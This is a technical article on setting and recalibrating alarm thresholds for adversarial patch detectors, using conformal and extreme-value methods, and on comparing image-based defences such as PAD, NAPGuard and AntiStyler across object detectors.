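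Co and colleagues took the quantiles for HyperNeuron from the same ImageNet training photographs that supplied the clean baseline. ResNet-50 was trained on these photographs and might respond differently to new ones, so images the network has never seen are a safer choice.

If HyperNeuron's setting for whole-image noise and its setting for patches each flag 5% of clean images, using both flags between 5% and 10%, depending on how much the alarms overlap. Co and colleagues' accuracy figures imply that, among clean photographs ResNet-50 classified correctly, the noise setting discarded 3.4%, the patch setting 2.6%, and the two together 4.2%. These rates are below 5%, presumably because photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong set off more alarms. A defender who wants to flag 5% overall can set each threshold to flag 2.5%, or measure the combined rate and adjust both thresholds.

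Deng, Rahman and Wright (2020), in *Detecting Adversarial Patches with Class Conditional Reconstruction Networks*, also set the threshold at the 95th percentile. In their method, a second network redraws the image from the features of the predicted class, and the anomaly score measures how much the result differs from the original. But they took the percentile from the test images, which fixed the false-positive rate at 5%, so the test couldn't show whether the rate would be the same on new images. A defender needs a separate calibration set to check that.

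### The conformal correction

Even with a separate calibration set, a threshold at the plain quantile is slightly too low. Suppose a defender has 500 clean images and wants a false-alarm rate of 1%. The plain quantile is the 495th smallest score, because five scores, or 1%, lie above it. On new clean images, a threshold at that score gives an average rate of 6/501, or about 1.2%.

*Conformal* methods correct for this by counting ranks. With $n$ calibration images and a target rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest score, where

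$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

For $n = 500$ and $\alpha = 1\%$, the formula gives 495.99 before rounding up, so the threshold is the 496th smallest score. The conformal rule guarantees that a new clean image raises an alarm with probability at most $\alpha$. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary tuning on held-out data, which aims for good results on those data but gives no guarantee for future data.

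The guarantee holds if the calibration images and the new clean image are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent random draws from the same source are exchangeable, but calibration photographs from July and a new photograph from December generally aren't.

The proof is short. Add the new image's score to the $n$ calibration scores and rank all $n+1$ from lowest to highest, assuming for now that no two are equal. By exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to $n+1$. It exceeds the $k$-th smallest calibration score only if its rank is at least $k+1$, and there are $n+1-k$ such ranks. Therefore

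$$\Pr[\text{false alarm}] = \frac{n+1-k}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

because $k$ is at least $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$. Ties can only lower this probability, since an alarm requires a strictly higher score. With 500 images and a target of 1%, the probability is 5/501, or just under 1%.

The proof holds for any network, layer or score formula, but it doesn't establish how many patches the score will catch. A score that gave every image a random number would satisfy the guarantee and catch only 1% of the patches.

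The lowest rate the rule can set depends on the number of images. A 1% rate requires at least 99 images, because with fewer the formula gives a rank that doesn't exist.

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, express the same idea as a p-value. With high scores counting as suspicious, the p-value of an image $x$ with score $s(x)$ is

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

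where $s_1, \dots, s_n$ are the calibration scores and # counts how many of them are at least as high as $s(x)$. The patch detector raises an alarm when $p(x) \le \alpha$. If one calibration image out of 500 scores at least as high as the new image, the p-value is 2/501, or 0.004. That has the same meaning on ResNet-50 as on Inception-V3, even though the raw scores on the two networks can differ by a factor of ten. A defender with several networks can therefore use one p-value cut-off for all of them, provided each has its own calibration scores.

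### How many clean images are enough?

The conformal guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets a defender might have drawn. The defender has only one, and it may contain unusually few high scores. The threshold is then too low for every image the camera takes afterwards.

Bates and colleagues give the exact spread, crediting earlier work. If the scores vary continuously and the images are independent, the true false-positive rate follows a beta distribution with parameters $\ell$ and $n+1-\ell$, where $\ell$ is $(n+1)\alpha$ rounded down. Its standard deviation is close to the familiar standard error of a proportion:

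$$\text{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n}}$$

For a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the standard error is 0.44 percentage points with 500 calibration images and 0.044 with 50,000. With 500 images, about 44% of calibration sets produce a threshold whose true false-alarm rate is above 1%, and 13% produce one whose rate is above 1.5%. As a share of the target, the error is roughly $1/\sqrt{n\alpha}$, where $n$ is the number of images and $\alpha$ is the target rate. A defender needs about $100/\alpha$ images to reduce the error to a tenth of the target, which is 10,000 images for a rate of 1% and 100,000 for 0.1%.

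These numbers assume independent images. Five hundred consecutive frames of one video may tell the defender little more than a handful of separate photographs.

A defender who can't tolerate an unlucky calibration set can choose a stricter rank. *VoteAlign* uses the Neyman–Pearson rule, which takes a second number $\delta$, the acceptable chance that the true rate exceeds the target. The threshold is the $k$-th smallest score for the smallest $k$ that satisfies

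$$\sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i} (1-\alpha)^i \alpha^{\,n-i} \le \delta$$

The left-hand side is the probability that the $k$-th smallest score is too low to keep the rate at or below $\alpha$. With 500 images, a target of 1% and $\delta = 5\%$, the rule selects the 499th smallest score instead of the 496th. The true rate then averages 0.40%, well under the target, and the higher threshold misses more patches. On network A from the invented example with normally distributed scores, a rate of 0.40% catches 95% of patches, compared with 97% at a rate of 1%. More calibration images reduce this cost:

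| Clean images | Standard error at a 1% target | Chance of a true rate above 1.5% (conformal rule) | Average rate with the stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.44 points | 13% | 0.40% |
| 5,000 | 0.14 points | about 0.1% | 0.78% |
| 50,000 | 0.044 points | negligible | 0.93% |

Both rules assume that the defender chooses the target before looking at the scores. A defender who may want to move the threshold later needs a bound that holds at every threshold simultaneously. Bates and colleagues derive several such bounds, one of which raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038 with 1,000 calibration images and 90% confidence.

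Sampling error also affects tests of patch detectors. In one comparison of SpaNN with NAPGuard, Byrd Victorica and colleagues used a published collection with 584 patched images and only 16 clean ones. A false-positive rate measured on 16 images can change only in steps of 6.25 percentage points. Even if none raised an alarm, the true rate could be as high as 17% (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

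### A cut-off chosen with patched images

Some researchers score clean and patched images together, draw the ROC curve, and pick the threshold that seems best. Their choice depends on how they define "best". In the example with five clean and five patched images and an AUC of 0.88, thresholds of 0.32, 0.50 and 0.75 each classify eight of the ten images correctly. The three are equally accurate, but one produces false alarms on 40% of clean images and another produces none.

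Rossolini and colleagues chose Z-Mask's alarm threshold from a ROC curve for 500 clean images and patched versions of them, but they don't state what criterion they used to pick the point on the curve. They had already used the same images to fit Z-Mask's eight trainable parameters, so the curve may look slightly better than it would on new images. They deliberately included weaker patches that caused less over-activation, partly because printed patches tend to cause less than digital ones.

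That was sensible, but the threshold then depends on the mixture of patches. With the patched scores assumed for network A, which average 4.5, the threshold that maximises the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate is 3.09, which flags 1.5% of clean images. If the defender's patches are weaker, with a mean score of 3.5, the best threshold falls to 2.70 and flags 8% of clean images, more than five times as many, even though the network and the clean images are the same.

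Optimising a summary score can go further wrong. Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain*, compared methods for detecting faint noise on ResNet-50, VGG-16 and a vision transformer. They chose a separate threshold for each combination of method, attack, network and image collection, always the one with the highest F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

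Precision here is the fraction of alarms, rather than boxes, that are correct, and recall is the true-positive rate. If half the images are attacked, flagging every image gives a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.667. Many of the F1 scores in the comparison are almost exactly 0.667. For example, on the transformer with ImageNet photographs, the DNR method scored 0.664 against every attack, so its best threshold almost certainly flagged nearly every image.

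Mizrahi and colleagues' method trains without attacked images, but choosing its threshold this way requires examples of the attack it is meant to detect. It is safer to set the threshold with clean images and use patched ones to check whether it catches enough attacks. A poor selection of patches then makes the measured detection rate misleading but doesn't change the number of false alarms.

### A fitted tail

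A quantile of the clean scores can't set a false-alarm rate much below one divided by the number of calibration images. With 5,000 clean images, a rate of 0.01% corresponds to half an image. For lower rates, a defender can use *extreme value theory* to fit a curve to the highest clean scores and extend it beyond them. This is possible because, as *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (2025) explains, the extremes of very different distributions approach a common family of shapes under mild assumptions.

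The usual procedure is called *peaks over threshold*. *FourStat* (2026), which deals with anomalies in time series, cites a 2017 paper by Siffer and colleagues for it. The defender picks a starting cut-off $u$, such as the 98th percentile of the clean scores, and records by how much each higher score exceeds it. A generalised Pareto distribution is then fitted to these excesses:

$$\Pr[S - u > y \mid S > u] = \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

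Here $\sigma$ sets the scale, and $\xi$ describes how slowly the tail dies away. If a share $p_u$ of the clean scores exceeds $u$, the alarm threshold for a target rate $\alpha$ is

$$t = u + \frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{p_u}{\alpha}\right)^{\xi} - 1\right]$$

Suppose a defender has 5,000 clean scores, of which 100 exceed a starting cut-off of 3.0, and the fit gives $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\xi = 0.2$. For a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, the threshold is 7.7. But with only 100 excesses, the estimate of $\xi$ has a standard error of about 0.12. If the true value of $\xi$ is 0.4 and $\sigma$ is unchanged, a threshold of 7.7 gives a false-alarm rate of 0.04%, four times the target, and the correct threshold would be 12.2.

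The starting cut-off must be high enough to exclude ordinary scores, to which the theory doesn't apply. *Beyond Static Thresholds* (2025), which studies attacks against mobile networks, warns that too high a cut-off leaves too few scores for the fit. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) uses the top 2% of scores and requires at least 30 excesses, so it needs about 1,500 calibration scores. It also notes that its target probability is not a guaranteed false-positive rate.

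FourStat describes a variant that fits a distribution to the highest score in each block of data. For a camera, a block might be an hour of video, so the defender could set the threshold directly from a target such as one false alarm a month.

Fitting a tail is most useful for very low rates, which are also the hardest to check. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026), a paper on monitoring data streams, notes that a fitted tail can in principle reach rates below 1/n, where n is the number of calibration scores, but it tests only 1% and 0.1%. None of these papers applies the method to adversarial patches. A threshold from a fitted tail is best treated as an estimate to check against the alarms the camera produces.

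### A trained classifier

A small trained network can replace some of the cut-offs a defender would otherwise set by hand. Jedi instead adjusts its inner cut-off to each image. With SpaNN's trained network, the defender does not have to choose a single saliency threshold. To train the network, Byrd Victorica and colleagues set aside 1,000 images for ImageNet and 250 for CIFAR-10, and made patched versions of them.

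SpaNN's output is a score between 0 and 1, not a probability. Training pushes it towards 0 for clean images and 1 for patched ones, but an alarm threshold of 0.5 doesn't correspond to any particular false-positive rate. On a new network, that threshold could flag almost nothing or almost everything. As with any other anomaly score, the threshold should be set using clean images held out from training.

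A classifier that no longer ranks patched images above clean ones also needs retraining. Byrd Victorica and colleagues say SpaNN's main limitation is that it must be retrained for each new context. They suspect that it might work to some extent on an unfamiliar network without retraining, but they did not test this.

*VoteAlign* averages the scores of three small trained classifiers and sets a threshold on the average with the Neyman–Pearson rule, which guarantees a limit on the false-alarm rate. A fourth classifier must confirm each alarm. Because it can only cancel alarms, the guarantee holds however badly it performs. In a test with 100,000 clean images, *VoteAlign* raised 27 false alarms and caught 99.97% of successful attacks. The best competing method raised 89 false alarms and caught 95.56%.

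The test used faint noise on a vision transformer, but the argument about cancelling alarms applies equally to patches. For example, a defender could set a threshold on first-layer activations and then, as Themis does, keep only the alarms where covering the suspicious region changes the network's answer. This second step could not raise the false-positive rate, but the combined rule would miss most ineffective patches, as Themis does.

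### Base rates and the cost of false alarms

At 30 independent frames a second, a false-positive rate of 1% means 18 false alarms a minute, or almost 26,000 a day. *ConformalGuard* (2026) gives a similar example for an email filter, where a 1% rate sends 500 legitimate emails a day to human reviewers and a 1.5% rate sends 750. The half-point difference would hardly show in a test with equal numbers of good and bad emails.

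False alarms are a bigger problem because patches are rare. Suppose one image in 10,000 contains a patch, and the patch detector catches 95% of them at a false-positive rate of 1%. Out of a million images, 100 contain a patch, and 95 of these raise an alarm. The detector also raises an alarm on 9,999 of the 999,900 clean images. Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, or 0.94%, are real, so whoever has to check them will probably soon stop.

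Lowering the false-positive rate would increase the share of alarms that are real far more than catching the remaining patches. Even catching them all would raise that share only to 0.99%. On network A, a false-positive rate of 0.01% would reduce the share of patches caught from 97% to 82%, but 45% of alarms would be real. A threshold for this rate is hard to set because the conformal rule needs at least 9,999 clean images, and about a million to keep the standard error to a tenth of the target rate.

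A defender who reviews images in batches can directly limit the share of alarms that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of a batch of $m$ images from lowest to highest, finds the largest $i$ for which the $i$-th lowest is at most $iq/m$, and flags the $i$ images with the lowest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that, with conformal p-values, the expected share of alarms that are false is at most $q$, averaged over calibration sets. The procedure can still require a large calibration set. If a batch of 10,000 images contains one patch and $q$ is 10%, flagging that image alone requires a p-value of at most 0.00001, which is possible only with at least 99,999 calibration images.

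Video frames are rarely independent, so false alarms often come in clusters. A striped awning may set off an alarm in every frame while it is in view, and then there may be no alarms for hours. Requiring alarms in several consecutive frames removes momentary false alarms but not those caused by the awning.

Combining p-values from many images can also cause too many false alarms, because the p-values all depend on the same calibration set. Fisher's test, a standard way to combine p-values, assumes they are independent. Bates and colleagues calculate that if a defender applies it to three times as many clean images as the calibration set contains, a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% becomes 20.5% for large samples.

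### A recalibration procedure

The following steps set a threshold for a new or changed network:

1. Freeze everything that affects the score, including the network's weights, the input size, the preprocessing and the numerical precision.

2. Divide the clean images into four sets, for choosing settings, computing the clean baseline, setting the threshold and checking the result. *VoteAlign* keeps 50,000 calibration images separate from its 100,000 test images and compares the original files to exclude duplicates. With video, divide by scene or day, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

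3. Choose the layer, the statistic and any saliency threshold by comparing AUCs on clean and patched images. Include the smallest patches that matter and some made on other networks. For whole-image noise, Co and colleagues optimised attacks against each candidate layer of ResNet-50, tested the mean and the standard deviation in all 16 blocks, and kept the combination with the highest average AUC. Rossolini and colleagues chose Z-Mask's layers by hand for each network and left an automatic procedure to future work.

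4. Compute the clean baseline on the chosen layer, retrain any classifier that the score uses, and then freeze the score.

5. Decide how many false alarms a day people can check, and divide by the number of images a day to get the target rate $\alpha$. Make sure the calibration set has at least $1/\alpha$ images, and preferably $100/\alpha$.

6. Score the calibration images, sort the scores, and take the conformal rank or the stricter Neyman–Pearson rank as the threshold.

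7. Count the alarms on the clean images reserved for checking. With a target of 1% and 10,000 images each for calibration and checking, the conformal rule should give about 100 alarms, and anything from 72 to 128 is normal. A count far below that range needs investigating too, because a threshold that is too high misses patches without any visible sign.

8. Paste patches into the reserved photographs and measure the true-positive rate, separately for effective and ineffective patches. Use many different patches, since a thousand photographs with the same three patches mostly test those three. If the rate is too low, return to step 3 and use fresh images for the later checks.

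Step 3 needs patches, but a defender without any can still narrow down the layers. Mizrahi and colleagues selected layers using only clean images, by measuring how well each layer's features separated the classes after some extra training. On ResNet-50, they used layers from the third onwards for a set of ImageNet photographs, from the fifth for CIFAR-10 and from the seventh for pictures of mammals. The best layers can therefore differ even between networks with the same architecture.

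The defender needs to recalibrate the threshold after any change that moves the clean scores, even if the network's accuracy stays the same. A new architecture has different layers, so the defender has to repeat the whole procedure. Fine-tuning (further training on new images) changes the filters and the scales learned in batch normalisation. Compression can remove whole filters or store activations with fewer bits, which often clips the largest activations, and many anomaly scores depend on these. A new input size changes both the number of positions in each feature map and the number that a patch covers. After fine-tuning, compression or resizing, the old layer may still be a good choice, so the defender can begin at step 4 and reconsider the layer only if step 8 gives poor results.

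It is hard to predict how far each of these changes will move a threshold. Byrd Victorica and colleagues plotted the measurements that SpaNN uses and found that they looked similar on INRIA and Pascal VOC, both tested with the same YOLOv2 network. The measurements differed more between ImageNet and CIFAR-10, which were tested with versions of ResNet-50 that had different weights and different input and output layers. This suggests that retraining a network can matter more than changing the photographs, although the images in ImageNet and CIFAR-10 also differ more from each other than those in INRIA and Pascal VOC do.

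A defender can check with little effort whether a small update matters by running steps 7 and 8 on the updated network with the old threshold. If the clean baseline has shifted, usually the number of false alarms will leave its normal range or the true-positive rate will drop.

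## Can a patch detector avoid recalibration by ignoring the network?

A defender can avoid most recalibration by using a patch detector that computes its anomaly score from the image alone. Replacing the protected network then doesn't change the scores of clean images, so the old alarm threshold gives the same false-positive rate. But the right threshold still depends on the camera's images, and the true-positive rate depends on what the patches look like.

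An activation-based score is a function $s(x, f)$ of the image $x$ and the network $f$, while an image-based score $s(x)$ depends only on the image. The image-based score's false-positive rate at threshold $t$, $\Pr[s(x) > t]$, therefore does not depend on $f$, so a defender with ten cameras and five networks needs at most ten thresholds instead of fifty. The same thresholds work for a new network only if the patch detector still receives the same pictures. If the new network takes smaller images and the defender shrinks the pictures before scoring them, the scores can change.

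Researchers often call such methods "model-agnostic", but some use the protected network at one step, and nearly all have settings that someone had to tune.

### Jedi and PAD

Jedi, which Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Jedi*, looks for regions with high *entropy*. It slides a window across the image and measures how varied the pixels in it are:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

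where $p_k$ is the share of pixels with brightness $k$. A plain grey window has an entropy of 0 bits, and one with 16 equally common shades has 4 bits. A window that is half black and half white has 1 bit, however the pixels are arranged. A two-coloured awning can therefore have lower entropy than a hedge, even if its sharp edges activate a network's first layer more strongly.

Jedi keeps image windows whose entropy exceeds a threshold and discards scattered ones. An autoencoder then completes the outline of the suspected patch, and Jedi fills in that area before the protected network processes the image. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) classes Jedi as model-agnostic because it uses only the input. Tarchoun and colleagues report that Jedi detects 90% of patches on average and reverses up to 94% of successful attacks.

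Jedi's entropy threshold depends on the image being checked, but also on statistics from clean images and constants chosen by experiment, as Byrd Victorica and colleagues explain. The autoencoder's output has its own cut-off, and the official code includes two autoencoders for different kinds of patches. Jedi also repairs images without raising an alarm. The version that Byrd Victorica and colleagues tested raises one only if the repair changes the network's output, so its alarm depends on the network and misses most ineffective patches.

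PAD, from 2024, produces two heatmaps of an image. One shows how unrelated each region's content is to its neighbours, and the other shows how much its spatial detail differs from theirs. PAD combines the two and applies a threshold based on statistics of the same image. Segment Anything (SAM), a general-purpose network that divides pictures into regions, then supplies the patch's outline. PAD needs no patched images for training and doesn't use the protected network.

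### SAC and NAPGuard

Other researchers train a separate network to recognise patches. Segment and Complete (SAC) uses a U-Net, a network that labels every pixel, to mark those belonging to a patch. NAPGuard uses a modified YOLOv5 that detects only patches. Its training emphasises the fine, sharp detail typical of optimised patterns, and a filter suppresses natural-looking features during detection. Byrd Victorica and colleagues used NAPGuard's highest detection confidence in an image as that image's anomaly score.

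NAPGuard still needs an alarm threshold and a frequency cut-off for its filter, but its training set matters more. It trains on patches from GAP, a collection of 25 kinds. Eight of these are in a harder test group and six in the hardest, which leaves eleven for training. A defender can move NAPGuard to a new network unchanged, but may have to retrain it when attackers adopt a new style of patch.

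### PatchBlock, APEX and AntiStyler

Three methods from 2026 try to avoid training on patches. In *PatchBlock*, Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2026) divide the image into chunks 50 pixels wide and compute the *mutual information* between each chunk and its neighbours. Mutual information measures how much the brightness of a pixel in one region reveals about the corresponding pixel in another:

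$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

If two regions each contain equal numbers of black and white pixels, their mutual information is 1 bit when every pixel in one matches its counterpart in the other, and 0 when the two are unrelated.

An *isolation forest* then looks for chunks with unusual values. It repeatedly cuts the data in two at random, and outliers end up alone after fewer cuts. With the values 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 5.0, a first cut placed at random between 1.0 and 5.0 has a 92.5% chance of isolating the 5.0. PatchBlock replaces the random cuts with ones chosen to separate the values clearly, which is faster. Finally, it simplifies the most unusual chunks, keeping 85% to 90% of their information, to weaken any patch they contain.

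Wang, Ni and colleagues, in *Adversarial Patch EXterminator*, describe APEX, which combines entropy, mutual information and edges. Unlike PatchBlock, it starts by collecting boxes from the object detector it protects. It keeps every box with a confidence of at least 0.1, far below the usual threshold, because a patch that hides a person rarely reduces the confidence to zero. Inside each box, one heatmap combines mutual information with entropy, and another marks abrupt changes in edges. APEX keeps the SAM regions that mostly overlap the highest 15% of the combined heatmap, then fills them in.

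In the PatchBlock paper, Chattopadhyay and colleagues found abnormally high mutual information in patches, while in the APEX paper, Wang and colleagues argue that a patch shares little information with its surroundings. Yet APEX's heatmap formula, as printed, gives higher values where mutual information is higher, which fits PatchBlock's observation better. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either region, so a blank wall scores near zero and a busy pattern can score high, which means APEX may partly be detecting busy patterns.

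*AntiStyler* looks for pixels with a "random" style. It measures style with *Gram matrices*, where each entry is the sum of the products of two feature maps' activations at each position. If two maps have activations (3, 0) and (2, 1), their entry is 3 × 2 + 0 × 1, or 6. Doubling all the activations would quadruple it. Adversarial regions tend to produce large entries, as random noise does, so AntiStyler alters the image to make its style less like noise and masks the pixels that change most. The activations always come from the first four convolutional layers of VGG19, so AntiStyler doesn't need recalibration when the protected network changes.

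| Method | What someone still has to set or supply | Use of the protected network |
|---|---|---|
| Jedi | Clean-image statistics, constants, a trained autoencoder | None, unless the alarm compares outputs |
| PAD | A rule for the threshold within each image | None |
| SAC | Training patches | None |
| NAPGuard | Training patches, a frequency cut-off, an alarm threshold | None |
| PatchBlock | Chunk size, share of chunks to alter | None |
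| APEX | Four main settings and a confidence cut-off | Supplies the boxes to search |
| AntiStyler | Cut-offs and filter sizes | None (uses VGG19) |

### Thresholds that always find something

PatchBlock, APEX and AntiStyler all use a cut-off relative to the image. PatchBlock treats the most unusual 1% of chunks as suspicious, and APEX starts from the top 15% of its heatmap. Relative cut-offs adapt to busy and plain scenes, but every image has a most unusual 1%, even if it contains no patch. These cut-offs can show where a patch would be, but a separate test is needed to decide whether there is one.

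AntiStyler relies largely on spatial filters to avoid masking parts of clean images. According to the supplement to *AntiStyler*, the raw mask lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP on one set of clean COCO images from 51.6% to 48.1%, so it was hiding parts of ordinary scenes. Adding filters that remove small, scattered regions and a final threshold returned the mAP to 51.6%. PatchBlock has no comparable step, and its published results don't show how much it lowers accuracy on clean images. To get an alarm from PatchBlock, a defender would have to take the outlier score of the most unusual chunk in each image and use clean images to set a threshold for that score.

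The confidence cut-off in APEX depends on the protected network. Wang and colleagues chose 0.1 by measuring how many people YOLOv3 found at different cut-offs. On COCO, it found 93.6% at 0.025, 80.9% at 0.1 and 68.0% at 0.15. If another network behaved like YOLOv3 but with confidences a third lower, it would find only 68% at 0.1, and APEX would never search the areas around the rest. Removing this step and searching the whole image would make APEX independent of the network, but in their tests it lowered mAP moderately, from 88.5% to 82.6% with ordinary patches and from 77.2% to 73.4% with naturalistic ones, which look like ordinary pictures.

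Wang and colleagues chose APEX's other four main settings by trying 625 combinations and keeping the one that found patches best. So although it trains no new network, they fitted its settings to examples of patches.

### One set of settings on eleven networks

Zheng, Sun and colleagues ran the broadest test of these methods in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (ICCV 2025). They made patches on 11 object detectors and tested nine defences against them, including Jedi, SAC, PAD, NAPGuard and the activation-based Z-Mask. For Jedi, SAC and PAD, they used the original papers' settings on every network. They trained NAPGuard, with its original settings, on GAP.

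The table shows, in percent, the average precision for people, averaged over attacks meant to hide them. The clean figures come from the supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*.

| Network | Clean | Patched, no defence | Jedi | SAC | PAD | NAPGuard | Z-Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 82.2 | 21.7 | 53.3 | 52.1 | 67.2 | 64.8 | 49.5 |
| YOLOv3 | 96.9 | 28.4 | 68.8 | 72.9 | 86.7 | 88.5 | 77.3 |
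| YOLOv4 | 94.4 | 40.0 | 61.7 | 69.4 | 75.6 | 86.6 | 61.7 |
| YOLOv5 | 94.9 | 46.0 | 64.5 | 64.9 | 82.3 | 83.9 | 62.7 |
| YOLOv7 | 95.6 | 65.1 | 70.0 | 74.2 | 76.0 | 77.7 | 69.3 |
| SSD | 81.3 | 16.6 | 47.5 | 46.8 | 69.2 | 65.5 | 56.7 |
| CenterNet | 92.1 | 14.7 | 49.4 | 47.8 | 69.0 | 64.0 | 45.5 |
| RetinaNet | 96.0 | 25.8 | 59.3 | 62.2 | 81.3 | 76.4 | 51.0 |
| Mask R-CNN | 97.2 | 28.9 | 66.9 | 67.4 | 83.0 | 84.5 | 57.2 |
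| Faster R-CNN | 96.9 | 46.4 | 68.1 | 65.8 | 80.1 | 85.8 | 62.3 |
| D-DETR (transformer) | 92.2 | 4.6 | 37.8 | 46.3 | 66.9 | 57.8 | 30.7 |
| Average | 92.7 | 30.7 | 58.9 | 60.9 | 76.1 | 75.9 | 56.7 |

All four image-based methods helped on every network without adjustment, but they helped more on some networks than others. NAPGuard recovered 88% of the lost precision on YOLOv3 but only 41% on YOLOv7. Part of this difference comes from the patches, because Zheng and colleagues made new ones for each network. The networks also differ in how well they detect objects in a repaired image.

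The clean images show this second effect separately. PAD doesn't use the protected network, so it should mask the same parts of a clean photograph whichever network comes next. Yet the masks lowered YOLOv7's score by 5.0 points and Faster R-CNN's by only 0.1. A detector that ignores the network therefore raises the same alarms for any network, but the effect of masking still depends on which network processes the image.

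The benchmark also includes one direct test of transfer, in which Zheng and colleagues tried a single patch on six networks. The patch was made on YOLOv2 to be detected as a person. Without a defence, the average precision for this nonexistent person was 35.4% on YOLOv2, 23.4% on YOLOv3, 10.6% on Faster R-CNN and 3.0% on SSD. NAPGuard reduced the average precision to about 1% or less on all six networks, and PAD reduced it to zero. Z-Mask reduced it on four networks but raised it on SSD from 3.0% to 12.0%. These results support using an image-based method against transferred patches, though they come from only one patch.

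Z-Mask's low average doesn't settle whether activation-based methods are worse. Its inventors chose its layers by hand for Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet and SSD, so those layers could have suited the other eight networks poorly. But Z-Mask recovered an average of 43% of the lost precision on those three and 40% on the other eight, so the choice of layers doesn't seem to be the main reason for its low average.

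The benchmark measures how well each method repairs the damage from patches, so the results don't show how often each method would raise an alarm. A method can locate patches well without being the best at repair. NAPGuard's masks matched the true patch areas most closely, but NutNet left the fewest successful attacks, although its masks were only average. NutNet looks for regions that an autoencoder trained on clean images can't reconstruct. NAPGuard and SAC lowered precision on clean images by less than 0.1 points on average, so they probably mask few clean regions that matter. Jedi lowered it by 4.8 points.

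### The 2026 methods on several networks

Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested PatchBlock on three classifiers, apparently with the same settings for each. Brown and colleagues' patch reduced accuracy to 3% or less on all three. PatchBlock restored it to 62.1% on VGG-19, 68.7% on ResNet-50 and 77.9% on a vision transformer, recovering between 82% and 93% of the lost accuracy. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also report that PatchBlock raised YOLOv4's average precision on INRIA from 14.28% to 92.86%. Those figures are close to 2/14 and 13/14, so the test may have included very few people.

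Wang and colleagues used the same APEX settings on Faster R-CNN and four versions of YOLO. Against AdvPatch, a widely used printed patch that hides people, APEX raised mAP from 39–44% to 86–90% across the five networks. The narrow range suggests that the confidence cut-off chosen on YOLOv3 also worked on the other four. However, three of those four are also YOLO networks, and all five are convolutional.

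The supplement to *AntiStyler* covers seven object detectors, including two transformers (DETR and RT-DETR2). The researchers tuned the settings for each image collection, not for each network. They took the patches from earlier papers, so many of the patches probably had to transfer. The table gives mAP on INRIA, with the last two columns averaged over the four naturalistic patches tested.

| Network | T-SEA patch, no defence | T-SEA patch, AntiStyler | Naturalistic, no defence | Naturalistic, AntiStyler |
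|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 17.6 | 94.9 | 60.3 | 73.8 |
| DETR | 23.3 | 90.0 | 62.3 | 62.6 |
| RT-DETR2 | 38.9 | 89.8 | 56.2 | 64.2 |
| SSD | 23.7 | 79.4 | 26.1 | 29.1 |
| YOLOv3 | 1.7 | 54.0 | 33.2 | 45.8 |
| YOLOv4 | 0.6 | 30.1 | 18.3 | 32.5 |
| YOLOv11 | 54.0 | 64.3 | 39.4 | 37.7 |

T-SEA patches are designed to transfer, and AntiStyler undid much of their damage on most networks. On naturalistic patches, AntiStyler's effect ranged from a gain of 14 points on YOLOv4 to a loss of nearly 2 on YOLOv11. The SSD figures may be unreliable. AntiStyler reportedly raised SSD's score on patched images to 79.4%, but SSD scored only 57.7% on clean images, so the two tests evidently differed in more than the patch.

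### Settings that depend on the images

AntiStyler's settings vary surprisingly widely between image collections for a method that needs no recalibration. Its final threshold was 0.5 for COCO, 0.6 for INRIA and 0.1 for APRICOT, and its smoothing filter was 51 pixels wide for COCO and 5 for INRIA. The researchers chose these values on separate validation images, which contained patches for COCO and INRIA. The INRIA validation set also included three of the test patches, two of them naturalistic, so the results for those three patches may be slightly too good.

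New scenery can also cause false alarms. When AntiStyler altered clean COCO images, it mostly masked vegetation and brightly coloured fabrics. APEX marked too much of the image in 27.5% of patched abstract paintings, whose strokes resemble patches. PAD did well on digital images, but several methods did better on photographs of printed patches because PAD often flagged people as patches. A defender who moves any of these methods to a new camera therefore needs new clean images and a new alarm threshold.

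### Naturalistic and unfamiliar patches

Image-based methods depend most heavily on what a patch looks like. Zheng and colleagues compared two ordinary attacks with two whose patches look like dogs. The table shows how many points of average precision each defence restored.

| Attack | Precision without defence | SAC | PAD | NAPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | 36.6 | +12.2 | +37.0 | +42.6 |
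| AdvPatch | 33.9 | +18.5 | +34.5 | +40.5 |
| GNAP (naturalistic) | 73.5 | 0.0 | +9.7 | +7.8 |
| DM-NAP (naturalistic) | 71.2 | +0.2 | +13.4 | +2.8 |

The naturalistic patches did less damage, which left less to restore. Since no network in the benchmark scores above 97.2% on clean images, a defence could restore at most 26 points against DM-NAP. Even so, SAC restored almost nothing and NAPGuard very little. PAD did better, perhaps because it doesn't learn what patches look like from examples.

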